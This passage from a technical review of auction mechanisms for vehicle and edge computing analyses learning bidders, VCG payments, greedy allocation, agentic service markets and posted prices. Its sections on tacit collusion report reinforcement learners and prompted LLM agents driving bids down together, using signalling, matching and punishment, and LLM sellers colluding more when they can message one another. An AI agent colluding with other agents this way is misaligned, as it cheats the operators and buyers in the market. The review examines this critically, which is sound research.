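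At a capacity of 70, failure rates fell across the whole group, and vehicles with low budgets improved the most. Tan and colleagues attribute this to waiting. Vehicles that bid less than average waited longer at every deadline, and all vehicles waited longer when their deadlines allowed it. The first finding groups vehicles by bid, not budget, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. The explanation is still plausible, because a vehicle that can't outbid its rivals can try again when there are fewer of them.

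### Learners against non-learners

Unlike the baseline vehicles, the learning vehicles can hold requests back and adapt to experience, and the unit ranks their requests by bid. The 40% therefore can't be credited to learning alone, and even less to the payment rule.

Simpler designs might achieve some of the same gains. Random waiting, which Wi-Fi devices use to avoid transmitting at the same moment, might have broken the baseline's cycle of overload and idleness. The unit could also have served the most urgent requests first without any bids. Tan and colleagues tested neither option.

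The simulation didn't include another payment rule either. A version in which winners paid their own bids, or in which nobody paid, would have shown whether the second-price rule contributes anything. The simulation shows only that vehicles with DRACO's learner did better than vehicles that submit everything at once, under an auction that the theorems don't fully describe.

### A traffic junction

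The second test placed the admission unit at the centre of a simulated four-way junction with a traffic light. Besides motion planning, each vehicle requested image segmentation, which labels the objects in a camera picture, every 500 milliseconds, and each result was due before the next request. The radio link got slower with distance, and vehicles transmitting at the same time shared it equally. At 40 metres, the simulated link carries 650 megabits a second. If 20 vehicles are transmitting, each gets 32.5 megabits a second, and uploading a 4-megabit image takes about 0.12 seconds of the half-second deadline.

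Tan and colleagues trained the vehicles in slow traffic with a capacity of 30. Failures fell to 2% during training and were 4% on fresh traffic data with the same settings, still below the baseline. They then cut the capacity to 20, tripled the driving speed to 30 kilometres an hour and let vehicles arrive about twice as often. The number of vehicles fluctuated between 14 and 30. Without further training, the learners still had fewer failures than the baseline, by a wider margin than in the original setting.

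This is good evidence that the learned strategy doesn't depend on one traffic level, but weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere, since both settings used the same junction, the same two services and the same radio model.

### Learners that beat their rivals

Winning now can leave a vehicle worse off later if it uses up the vehicle's money or keeps it from a better opportunity. In *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, Tan, Khalili and Karl (2022) built a second version, DRACO2, for delayed rewards. They tested it in 150-step games where six bidders competed for one item per step. Losing bidders paid a fee for taking part, and a winner could not bid again until it had finished the job.

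The bidder learns its total earnings only at the end of the game, so it has to work out which actions mattered. DRACO2 trains a network to predict the final reward from the recent steps. One layer of that network gives each step a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Each step's payoff is multiplied by its weight, so a profitable step that contributed little to the final result counts for little in training. The bidder also gets a bonus for situations it predicts badly, which encourages it to explore.

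Two bidders used DRACO2, two used a version without the weights and two used DRACO's original learner. The DRACO2 bidders earned the most, but the six bidders' total payoff was lower than when they all used DRACO2. Even when all six used it, only four reached the maximum payoff.

The group then replaced the final reward. Instead of its own earnings, each bidder received a fairness score for the whole group,

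*J* = (Σ*x*)² / (*n*Σ*x*²),

where *x* is the total payment to a bidder and *n* is the number of bidders. If four bidders receive 3 each and two receive nothing, *J* is 144/216, or two thirds. If all receive the same, it is 1. With this reward, the bidders earned more on average and shared the earnings more evenly than when each pursued its own profit.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the fairness reward serves both the individual and the group. But they changed every bidder's goal at once, and did not test whether one bidder could do better by keeping the profit goal while the other five pursued fairness. Their first experiment suggests that it might. A designer can therefore set the fairness reward for programs it controls, but the reward does not yet give an independent owner a reason to adopt it.

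The measure of welfare also counts only the bidders' payoffs. In one game, the bidders sold a service to a buyer and earned their price times the length of the job. If they all charged more, their total payoff would rise at the buyer's expense, and the paper does not report what the buyer paid. The other game used the second-price rule, but the paper prints the winner's payoff as its bid minus the price, where one would expect its value minus the price. A winner could then increase its payoff by bidding more, so the game is a weak test of how people with real values would bid.

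### Vehicles with changing priorities

The 2024 version, called MOODY, lets each vehicle weigh six objectives privately and change the weights at any time. Three objectives concern the auction: a high payoff, few lost bids and short waits. The other three are few long-run failures, high server utilisation and a fair distribution of payments.

Training starts offline. Each simulated vehicle practises with random weights for a few steps and sends its corrections to a coordinator, which combines them into one general model. Every vehicle then starts with this model and retrains it alone, without the coordinator, whenever its predictions of its long-term reward become less accurate than their average over the last ten.

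The test used a similar junction, with a capacity of 60 in training and only 10 afterwards.

| | MOODY | DRACO2 | Actor-critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness score | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MOODY's reduction in failures | – | 16% | 30% |
| Retraining after deployment | 9–15% of the time, when needed | once, for 10,000 steps | none |

The last row makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the competing methods had less chance to adapt to the much smaller capacity. Some of MOODY's gain may come from continued training rather than from handling several objectives.

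When MOODY and DRACO2 vehicles shared the junction, the MOODY vehicles did as well as before. The DRACO2 vehicles had fewer failures than when all vehicles used DRACO2. This halved the gap between the two groups, regardless of how many MOODY vehicles were present. So a better learner doesn't always win at its rivals' expense, though it did in the 2022 games.

The paper is less clear about whether servers should be more or less heavily used. MOODY rewards vehicles for high utilisation, whereas DRACO rewarded them for low utilisation, yet the paper counts a 5 to 14% drop as a success. The improvement an operator would notice is probably the steadier load, which varied 19% less than with DRACO2.

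Decision time could be a problem on the road. MOODY took 58 milliseconds to make a decision on a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer. The 6 milliseconds in the paper's abstract is an estimate for a newer board, assumed to be ten times faster. A motion planning request has to finish within 100 milliseconds, so on the tested hardware the decision would take up more than half of that time before the vehicle submitted its bid.

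### Low bids without an agreement

None of the three vehicle papers reports how prices moved as the vehicles learned. This matters because learning bidders might discover that they all do better by bidding low. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors reach the outcome of an agreement without making one.

DRACO's option to wait makes it easy for vehicles to take turns instead of bidding against each other. In the earlier example with one slot, vehicles A and B end up with −1 and −2 when both bid, but either gets the slot for free if the other waits. Taking turns would give A an average of 4.75 and B an average of 4.25 per round, ignoring what happens to the request that waited. Social welfare would rise from 8 to an average of 9, but the operator would collect nothing instead of 11. This would be a good result for an operator that wants only steady load and few failures, but not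 for one that has to pay for its servers.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, studied whether simple learning programs find low bids by themselves. Two bidders competed for an item worth 1 to each of them, in 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each possible bid will earn now and later, usually picks the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. A rational bidder in a single auction would bid the highest amount allowed, just below 1. The programs ended up bidding that amount in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

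The difference comes from how the programs behave after one of them deviates. Suppose both bid 0.2, and one tries a higher bid and wins. The other now loses at 0.2 and starts trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it moves down to just above its rival's, and the two soon return to a low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so lowering that bid saves nothing, and the two settle at a higher level.

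Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price bids rose to the competitive level when the programs received, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The programs then lowered their estimates for bids below that amount, which would have earned nothing in that auction. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules.

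*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023, updated March 2026) shows that the safer auction rule depends on the kind of bidder, although the evidence above favours DRACO's second-price rule. Rawat varied the auction format, number of bidders, learning settings and budgets together, in hundreds of trials of up to 100,000 auctions each.

| Bidding program | Revenue effect of more bidders, relative to the average | Format with more revenue |
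|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 11% | no clear difference |
| Q-learning, values that depend partly on others' information | 12% | second-price, slightly |
| LinUCB, which predicts payoffs from current conditions | 29% | second-price |
| Budget pacing, which spreads spending over time | 27% and 18% in two versions | first-price |

Competition mattered much more than the details of the learning program. The best format changed once budgets limited the bidders. The table has no row for bidders like DRACO's vehicles, which both learn and have budgets, and neither result shows which format would earn their operator more.

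Low revenue alone doesn't prove collusion either. Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" because programs that explore too little, save their budget or punish rivals can all produce the same low prices. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* shows that first-price auctions earn less even without collusion if bidders maximise their return on spending. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to intervene. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether learning agents punished a rival that deviated from the group's pricing, and whether high prices survived when the agents ignored future profits. In two cases with low demand, the evidence pointed to tacit collusion combined with market power. In a third case with equally suspicious prices, it pointed to market power alone. The same tests would work on simulated vehicles. For instance, researchers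 could make one vehicle bid high for a few rounds and watch how the others respond.

Theory also gives a reason not to assume that DRACO's vehicles won't collude. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two sellers can't keep prices high if both use learners that stop choosing actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative. Ordinary fictitious play is such a learner, but Q-learning is not, because it may accept a loss now for a gain later, and so it can learn that undercutting a rival starts a price war. DRACO's critic has the same kind of foresight, since it estimates the value of the situation that follows each action and takes account of earlier prices. The theorem would not protect a second-price auction in any case, because it eliminates actions that are strictly worse, and a low bid in such an auction often earns exactly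 as much as an honest one.

### Language models as bidders

Programs built on language models bring knowledge of economics with them, so they may not need a million auctions to find low bids. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro bid for network capacity over ten rounds. Each agent's share of the capacity equalled its share of all bids, and it paid what it bid. In the two-agent case the whole capacity was worth 2 to an agent, so an agent that bid *x* against *y* earned

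2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If both agents bid 0.5, each earns 0.5 and neither gains by changing its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. Both bidding 0.1 is not an equilibrium, because an agent whose rival bids 0.1 would earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit moved to the equilibrium. Agents told only to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their bids slowly and ended up at levels that depended on where they had started. With the third prompt, agents were told that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, and were advised to signal by bidding low, match low bids and punish high ones. Their bids fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2, and over successive runs they settled near the outcome with the highest total profit.

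In one round, the agent that had bid 0.1 against 0.2 kept its bid to encourage the other to come down. It earned 0.57, when its best reply to 0.2 would have earned 0.94. This shows that the model can follow a collusive plan at the expense of immediate profit, but not that it would invent one, since the prompt contained the plan. Yao and colleagues call the result cooperation and the social optimum, but they count only the bidders' profits. The capacity was worth 2 in total whatever the agents paid, so when both bid 0.1, the lower bids only move 0.8 from the network's owner to the agents.

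Other experiments suggest that language models can collude without such a script, at least in small markets. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models that could not communicate decided when to accept a payout that a platform offered in repeated auctions. Small groups obtained more than the competitive price, while larger groups went back to competing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another, and that mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion. Based on group size, collusion seems fairly unlikely at a junction with 30 vehicles, but it looks like a risk at night when there are three vehicles and a single free slot.

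The information the operator reveals may matter as much as the number of bidders. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see each bid. When they saw only the sum of all bids, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, although the sum was enough to calculate their profits. DRACO's vehicles see a price and the overall load but no individual bids, so they cannot tell which vehicle stopped cooperating, which makes it harder to punish. Vehicles could still take turns waiting, because neither could do better than wait while the other submitted.

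## Truthful auctions for tasks made of several dependent steps

DRACO sells each service in a separate auction, which works when two services together are worth the sum of their separate values. This condition fails for tasks made of dependent steps. For example, an alert about a road accident may need a camera feed, an edge server that extracts the images and a cloud model that interprets them, and any two of these are worthless without the third. Agents therefore have to bid for combinations of services, and the operator has to work out which combinations fit together.

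### Charging each winner for what it displaces

The VCG mechanism can handle such bids. Suppose a server has 2 units of capacity. Agent A needs both units for a task worth 10, B needs 1 unit for a task worth 7, and C needs 1 unit for a task worth 6. The operator picks the combination with the highest total reported value, which is B and C with 13. Each winner pays the highest total value the other agents could have reached without it, minus the total value they reach when it takes part.

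| Winner | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 (A wins) | 6 (C) | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 (A wins) | 7 (B) | 3 | 3 |

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show why lying doesn't help B. B's gain is its own value plus C's reported value, minus 10. The first two terms add up to the total welfare of the allocation, and B's report can't change the 10. B therefore gains most when the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total, counting B at its true value, and an honest report makes the operator do that.

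The guarantee doesn't cover agents who misreport together. Suppose A's task is worth 15. With honest reports, A wins and pays 13. If B and C both report 15, they win instead, and each pays nothing because the other's report alone matches A's. Welfare falls from 15 to 13, and the operator collects 0 instead of 13. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Dual-Currency VCG Auction Mechanism for Resource Allocation in IoV*, name such collusion as one obstacle to using VCG in vehicle networks. Another is that some bidders have no explicit formula for their utility to report.

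### Why a good allocation is not enough

Three tasks are easy to compare by hand, but finding the best combination of many multi-step tasks is NP-hard in general. A natural shortcut is the greedy rule, which considers tasks from most to least valuable and accepts each one that still fits.

In the example, the greedy rule accepts A first, and B and C no longer fit. If the operator keeps the VCG payment formula, A pays 13, the total that B and C lose, for a task worth 10. B gets nothing. But if B reports 11 instead of 7, the greedy rule accepts B, skips A because only one unit is left, and accepts C. B pays 4, as before, and gains 3 by lying. A can also gain by lying, because reporting less than 7 avoids its loss of 3.

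B's lie raised welfare from 10 to 13. The formula ties each agent's gain to total welfare, so an agent lies only to steer the algorithm towards a better result. Such lies can still lead to a bad result, because each agent has to guess what the others will report. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with a single item that goes to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values it at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would then do better to bid just below Bob, Bob would respond by bidding lower still, and Carol, who values the item least, may end up with it.

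Nisan and Ronen prove that the problem is almost universal. In auctions for combinations of items, VCG payments with an inexact algorithm are never truthful if the algorithm meets the modest requirement of giving any item that only one agent wants to that agent. The operator can still keep VCG payments truthful by limiting the possible allocations in advance and finding the exact best among them. For example, it could sell the 2 units only as one block. A would win and pay 7, and honest bidding would be every agent's best strategy, but welfare would be 10 instead of 13. If only B and C bid, one unit would stand idle although somebody wanted it.

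An operator that wants to keep the greedy rule can change the payments instead. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proves that greedy allocation is truthful for bidders who each want one particular combination, provided each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Under this rule, A pays 7. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for a task worth 7. Bidding truthfully is therefore the best strategy, but welfare remains at 10.

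Nisan and Ronen propose a third repair, the second-chance mechanism, in which agents attach a suggestion to their honest reports. B reports 7 and asks the operator to try the greedy rule with B's bid set to 11. The operator runs the rule with each bid and keeps the result that is better under the reported values. B and C win, and B gains its 3 without lying. The guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness because it assumes that agents can submit any lie they know of as a suggestion instead.

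### One arriving user at a time

Another way to solve the problem exactly is to make it small. *Truthful Computation Offloading Mechanisms for Edge Computing* (Ma and Mashayekhy, 2020) does this with COPM, a mechanism that handles users one at a time as they arrive and chooses a placement and price for each. The system has several cloudlets, which are small data centres with their own wireless access points. A user may connect through one cloudlet and compute at another.

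A new user reports its task size and the longest delay it will tolerate. For every pair of access point and server, the coordinator adds the new user's own delay to the extra delay it would cause current users, both converted into money. It picks the pair with the lowest sum, and the user pays for the others' extra delay. With eight cloudlets there are at most 64 pairs, so the coordinator can try them all. If the delay on the chosen pair exceeds the user's limit, the task goes to a remote cloud.

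Ma and Mashayekhy prove that no user gains by misreporting its delay limit, but their proof compares only edge placements and leaves out the cloud. This omission matters at the prices in their simulation, where an hour of delay to a current user costs $50 and an hour of the new user's time is worth $1. Since the limit is at most 300 seconds above the minimum delay, the edge service is worth at most about 8 cents to the new user. If that user joins a server already running one medium-sized task of 30 megabytes, it delays that task by about 32 seconds and has to pay about 44 cents. If the cloud is free and of some use to it, the user would do better to understate its limit so that the coordinator sends its task there. Letting users decline the price would remove this incentive.

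In a three-hour simulation with 1,200 arrivals an hour, delays were shorter with COPM than when each new user picked the fastest pair for itself. Letting users choose this way overloaded some access points and servers, and it did worst as the number of users grew. However, the charge covers only harm to users who are already there, so someone who arrives just before a rush pays very little, even though their task slows down everyone who comes next.

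### Limits that nest and limits that cross

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) ask when an operator can solve the whole problem exactly with the simple greedy rule. Their agents are AI programs that buy services whose steps run on devices, edge servers and clouds with different owners. In their example, a city runs a traffic monitoring agent that depends on street-level servers and a cloud provider's model. Raw video must stay within the city's systems, the provider sets its own terms, and neither side will hand over control of its machines.

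Each step has limited capacity, and a task uses capacity at every step its service depends on. These limits nest if, for any two steps, the sets of services that depend on them do not overlap, or one set contains the other. The limits cross if two of these sets overlap but neither contains the other.

Suppose there are two edge servers, P and Q, each with room for one task, and the same three agents want different services.

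| | A's task (10) | B's task (7) | C's task (6) | Greedy total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested limits | needs P | needs P | needs Q | 16 (A and C) | 16 |
| Crossing limits | needs P and Q | needs P | needs Q | 10 (A) | 13 (B and C) |

In the nested case, A displaces only B, which is worth less than A. In the crossing case, A displaces B at one server and C at the other, and B and C together are worth more than A. The same problem occurs on the server with 2 units.

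The reasoning extends to any number of steps, as long as every task takes up one unit at each step it needs. When limits nest, the steps that a task depends on form a chain, from the one that serves the fewest services to the one that serves the most. If a new task doesn't fit, the operator can remove one task from the first overfull step. This also frees a place at every later step in the chain, because those steps carry the removed task too. Accepting a task therefore never displaces more than one other, and since the greedy rule considers the most valuable tasks first, the displaced task is never worth more than the accepted one. Jack Edmonds proved that in such cases the greedy rule finds the most valuable set of tasks that fits.

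Limits always nest when the dependencies form a tree, so that no step lies on two branches. Lovén and colleagues prove the same for networks built by joining parts in series or in parallel. Because the greedy rule finds an optimal allocation in these cases, VCG payments make it truthful. The result covers single rounds and assumes that each task needs one service and that an agent's tasks don't depend on one another, for example through a shared budget. To calculate an agent's payment, the operator has to remove all of that agent's tasks at once. Only buyers report values in this model, so the payments never produce a deficit, as they can when sellers also have to be paid.

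### What a single crossing does

Lovén and colleagues simulated three small networks, each with one device node, three edge nodes and four services. In the first, a tree, each service depended on one edge node. The second, a crossing network, added one dependency to the tree, so that one service needed two edge nodes. In the third, a fan, every service needed all three edge nodes. The fan still counts as nested because the same services depend on each edge node. Tasks were worth between 1 and 2 before delay reduced their value. At high load, agents asked for 35% more than the network could handle.

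On the crossing network, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of high-load rounds, 1.3% of medium-load rounds and no low-load rounds. It never missed on the tree or the fan, as the theorem requires. Even in the worst of the 2,000 high-load rounds, it reached 95.3% of the best total welfare, so an operator with honest customers would have little reason to replace it.

Agents can exploit the gaps, which is the bigger problem. To measure this, Lovén and colleagues let one agent at a time try a set of false reports while the others reported honestly. The agent could raise or lower all its values, change them task by task, swap its highest and lowest values or hide some of its tasks. The researchers repeated the search at 20 levels of contention, with 8 to 90 agents and 10% to 100% of normal capacity.

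On the tree and the fan, agents gained nothing beyond rounding error from false reports. On the crossing network, they gained by lying at all 13 levels where the greedy rule was inexact and at none of the 7 where it was exact. With 90 agents and full capacity, the gain averaged 0.151 and reached 0.364 in one run. A typical task is worth about 0.76 after the shortest possible delay, so the average gain was about a fifth of a task's value.

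These figures are close to the most an agent could expect to gain by lying. The 0.151 is the largest gain that any agent found in any round, averaged over ten runs. The search tried each report against the other agents' bids and kept the best one, but real agents don't know those bids. In a separate test, agents that inflated or lowered all their values by a fixed factor in every round lost money on average, even on the crossing network. Lying is profitable only for an agent that can tell when the greedy rule is about to go wrong.

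A truthful auction is still possible on the crossing network. Its services can be ordered so that each node serves only consecutive ones. For limits of this form, linear programming finds the exact optimum quickly even on large problems, and VCG payments would then be truthful again. Lying on this network therefore works only because of the greedy shortcut. Exact optimisation becomes hard only in more tangled networks.

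Crossing limits can come from rules as well as from machines. Lovén and colleagues limited the total number of tasks that two services on the tree, in different owners' domains, could run. This joint limit crossed the existing ones, and the greedy rule became inexact in 14.4% of rounds. Splitting the joint limit into a fixed share for each domain made the rule exact again. With demand spread evenly over the services, the split reduced the number of admitted tasks by about 11% but welfare by only 2%.

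A shared tool can also make the limits cross. The researchers recorded AI agents that planned a task, called two tools and combined the results. A single recording produced nested limits, but the limits crossed when the researchers combined two recordings so that both used the same tool stage. They built this combination themselves, so it shows how a crossing can arise but not how often. At high load, their market reached 90% of the best total on the single workload but only 56% on the combined one. The crossing can't explain much of that gap, because the greedy rule missed the optimum in only 2.6% of those combined rounds, and then by about 0.1%.

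### A market that searches for prices

The VCG auction computes its payments from all agents' reports. A more familiar kind of market raises prices where demand exceeds capacity and lowers them where it doesn't. In the version Lovén and colleagues tested, prices adjust for 15 steps per round. If demand is still too high, the market admits the agents with the largest reported surplus, which is reported value minus price.

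Agents can gain by exaggerating their values in that last step. Suppose the search stops at a price of 3, and two agents want the one remaining place, which is worth 5 to one and 4.5 to the other. If the second reports 5.5, its reported surplus rises from 1.5 to 2.5, above the honest agent's 2. It wins the place, pays 3 and gains 1.5.

The same search for profitable lies found them in this market even on the tree.

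| Levels of contention at which lying paid, out of 20 | Tree | Fan | Crossing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy allocation with VCG payments | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Market that searches for prices | 12 | 0 | 9 |

The best lie was usually to overstate all values by 10 to 30%. On the tree, agents gained from lying in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% at a tenth of full capacity. The average gain from lying peaked at 0.194, with 90 agents and the least capacity. Nested limits make the exact allocation easy to find, but truthfulness also requires the operator to use that allocation and charge VCG payments. In this case, ordinary prices gave agents the strongest incentive to lie when the system was most crowded, which is when it most needs correct values.

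### Selling a simplified bundle

For networks with crossings, Lovén and colleagues propose an intermediary, called an integrator, that takes over a group of connected steps and sells them as one bundle with one capacity. Buyers no longer see the steps inside. If P and Q become a single bundle with room for one task, the limits in the earlier example nest again. A wins, pays 7 and has no reason to lie, but total value is 10 instead of 13. Bidding stays truthful for the reason Nisan and Ronen give, which is that the operator finds the exact best allocation within a smaller set.

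In the simulation, the integrator merged two edge nodes of the crossing network, each with room for 50 tasks. The bundle had room for only 50 tasks in total, because some services could need both nodes. Separately, the nodes could have served 50 tasks for one service and 50 for another at the same time. The table gives the results at high load for the price-searching market with honest agents.

| | Admitted tasks per round, without and with the bundle | Welfare, without and with the bundle | Change in median delay |
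|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing network | 92.4 → 74.6 | 58.9 → 56.5 | −17% |
| Tree | 95.0 → 74.6 | 61.7 → 56.8 | −16% |
| Fan | 36.8 → 49.4 | 26.5 → 33.3 | +9% |

On the crossing network, bundling made the greedy rule exact for what the integrator offered, but 19% fewer tasks were admitted. Welfare fell by only 4%, because a less crowded network finishes tasks sooner. The shorter delay therefore comes mostly from admitting fewer tasks. The tree had no crossing to remove, so bundling only reduced its admitted tasks and welfare. On the fan, every service already needed all the merged nodes, so bundling them removed no option that buyers could have used. More tasks were admitted there, partly because bundling lowered the minimum price of a complete service.

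The integrator also smoothed prices by averaging each new price with earlier ones. With smoothing, the crossing network admitted 78.7 tasks and welfare rose to 59.7, slightly above the level without a bundle. But these results assume that the integrator adds no delay. Once translating requests between systems took 31 to 41 milliseconds per task, the delay advantage disappeared.

The proposal also depends on an honest integrator. In one test on the fan, Lovén and colleagues set a bundle's advertised capacity to 150 places, the sum of its three edge nodes, although every task needed all three and only 50 could run. The market admitted about 67 tasks per round, 17 more than the network could deliver. An integrator paid per admitted task might have a reason to overstate capacity too, but the model leaves this question open.

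### A posted price that follows demand

Truthful reports matter less if the operator doesn't ask for values. Lovén and colleagues compared their market with posted prices, which agents can only accept or refuse. One version adjusted the price to demand. After each round it multiplied the markup over the minimum price by

1 + η(ρ − ρ*),

where ρ is the demand at the current price as a fraction of capacity, ρ* is the target and η sets the speed. With a target of 0.8, a speed of 0.1 and demand at 1.3, a markup of 2 rises to 2.1. Agents that accept the price get places in order of arrival until capacity runs out.

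The tests covered the three networks with and without an integrator, six cases in all. At high load, the demand-responsive price produced more welfare than the market in four of the six. Its largest lead was 3.9% of the best achievable welfare, and the market's leads in the other two cases were about 1%. At medium load, the market produced more welfare in all six.

The comparison is biased towards the market, since the researchers assumed honest reports and the market is easiest to manipulate at high load. The posted price gives agents less to exploit. An agent could refuse an offer to lower later prices, but with 90 agents, each has little influence on prices.

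The posted price needs tuning instead. The researchers tried 60 combinations of speed and target on separate runs at the same load, which an operator might not have. A fixed posted price did worse than the market in every case where its level was chosen for the wrong load. The ranking of the designs also changed when delay rose more steeply with load. For a crowded network with strategic agents, the demand-responsive price still looks like the safer choice, unless the operator can run the exact auction.

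### Bids that describe completion times

In *Joint Offloading and Service Selection via Matching and Auction Theory* (Picano, Paolieri and colleagues, 2026), providers compete to carry out each step of a user's task, whereas the auctions above sell capacity to users. The user gives the task to an edge node, which holds a separate auction for each step and then coordinates the work. The system aims to maximise the combined reward of edge nodes and providers.

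Providers can't promise an exact time, so each bids a range, for example 2 to 4 seconds, and the auction treats every time in the range as equally likely. One bid beats another if it has at least an even chance of finishing first. For ranges of this kind, the rule amounts to comparing midpoints. The winner's reward after finishing in time *t* is

½ − *F*(*t*),

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that the runner-up, according to its own bid, would have finished by then. Suppose the winner bid 2 to 4 seconds and the runner-up 3 to 6.

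| Winner's actual time | Chance that the runner-up would have finished | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds or less | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 seconds | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 4.5 seconds | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 seconds or more | 1 | −0.50 |

A winner that bid honestly earns 0.42 on average. A provider that needs 4 to 8 seconds could win by claiming 2 to 4, but it would lose 0.33 on average. As in a second-price auction, a provider's own bid determines whether it wins, while the runner-up's bid and the actual time determine what it earns.

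Picano and colleagues conclude that rational providers bid honestly. Their argument is informal, and it fails for some providers if bid ranges can have any width. For example, a provider that takes 0.5 seconds one time in ten and 5.5 seconds otherwise averages 5 seconds, and an honest bid under their conversion rule could be 0.5 to 9.5. This bid beats a rival's 5 to 5.4 because its midpoint is lower. But the provider would finish after the rival nine times out of ten and lose 0.4 on average. The simulations avoid the problem by fixing the ratio between the longest and shortest time in every bid, so that a single number describes each bid and an honest provider wins only when it can expect a reward of at least zero.

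The reward formula has weaknesses that a fixed ratio doesn't fix. It leaves out the cost of doing the work, so a provider with expenses would want to win only when its expected reward exceeds them, and would bid slower times than it can deliver. The reward also can't fall below −0.5, so a provider that has passed the end of the runner-up's range loses nothing more by being even later.

The separate auctions also ignore how the steps depend on one another. If two steps run in parallel and the next has to wait for both, finishing the shorter one early doesn't help the user, but its provider earns just as much for speed as the provider of the longer one.

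Each auction is easy to solve exactly, since the edge node only has to find the two best bids, but assigning users to edge nodes with limited capacity is NP-hard. Picano and colleagues use a matching procedure for the assignment that doesn't guarantee the best result. Users propose to the node with the most free capacity, and nodes prefer the users that promise the highest reward. The design doesn't make users truthful. Picano and colleagues acknowledge that a user can offer an arbitrarily high price to get the node it wants.

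The simulations used eight-step tasks, with measured response times from a 2008 collection of web services. The matching procedure needed an average capacity of 1.8 per edge node to reach a set service target. A version in which nodes chose users at random needed 2.6, and a standard matching procedure that didn't update preferences needed 4.2. The target left 80% of users without service, so these figures describe a heavily overloaded system. A scoring method that used the same information without the matching procedure did almost as well, which suggests that the information in the bids matters more than how nodes and users are matched.

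The simulations included providers that were slower than promised, but none that bid strategically, so only the argument supports the claim that providers bid truthfully. Lovén and colleagues, by contrast, searched for profitable lies and found where their guarantee fails.

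## Markets in which devices are paid to do each other's work

In most of the auctions so far, only the buyers had private information, because the operator owned the servers and had no cost to hide. But spare computing power often belongs to someone else, such as the owner of an idle phone, the driver of a parked car or a shop with a small base station for its staff. Only these owners know their costs, and nobody can make them take on a stranger's task. The system goal in this section is social welfare, except in the first case, where it is total delay.

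### What a payment has to cover

A phone that runs someone else's task uses battery charge for computing and radio communication. In *Designing Security-Aware Incentives for Computation Offloading via Device-to-Device Communication*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016) also consider the risk of infection, because a phone can catch a virus when it accepts data directly from strangers. In their model, an infected phone can't earn until it recovers, and its owner bears a cost for every hour of recovery.

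Suppose a task uses 1 cent of battery charge, 5% of requesters are infected, an infected requester passes the virus on 20% of the time, and recovery takes 10 hours at 3 cents an hour. The expected cost of infection is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.3 cents per task. The payment has to exceed 1.3 cents plus the expected loss of income while the phone recovers.

A base station also has its own users to consider. Suppose two stations can each process 75 tasks a second. Station A receives 70 tasks a second and station B receives 30. With the queueing formula from the first section, A's users wait 200 milliseconds and B's users 22. If A sends 20 tasks a second to B over a fast link, everyone waits 40 milliseconds. A's users gain far more than B's users lose, but B does two thirds more work and its users wait almost twice as long, so B's owner should refuse unless paid.

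### Base stations that share work without payments

Chen, Zhou and Xu (2017), in *Computation Peer Offloading for Energy-Constrained Mobile Edge Computing in Small-Cell Networks*, studied about ten such stations on one local network. The system goal is the lowest total delay over time, subject to a long-term energy budget for each station. Every station has a counter that rises when it uses more energy than its budget allows and falls when it uses less, without dropping below zero. In each period of a minute or more, a station's cost is

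*V* × (delay of its users' tasks) + (its counter) × (its energy use),

where *V* sets the importance of delay. A station that has overspent becomes an expensive place to compute, so less work should go there until its counter falls.

The network can be run in two ways. In the cooperative one, a controller minimises the sum of all stations' costs. It moves work from busy stations to idle ones until another move would add more in network congestion than it saves. The average delay exceeds what a planner who knew the future could achieve by at most a constant divided by *V*. A larger *V* brings the delay closer to that optimum but allows larger temporary energy overruns.

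In the selfish version, the stations take turns, and each divides its tasks among the stations to minimise its own cost. The potential-game proof from the second section doesn't work here, because a task uses energy at the station that runs it but not at the one that sent it. Chen, Zhou and Xu use a different method to prove that an equilibrium exists.

| | Cooperative | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Average computation delay per task | 1.25 seconds | 2.07 seconds |
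| Total cost relative to the cooperative solution | 1 | 1.54 on average, 2.42 at most |
| Largest part of the delay | computing | congestion on the local network |

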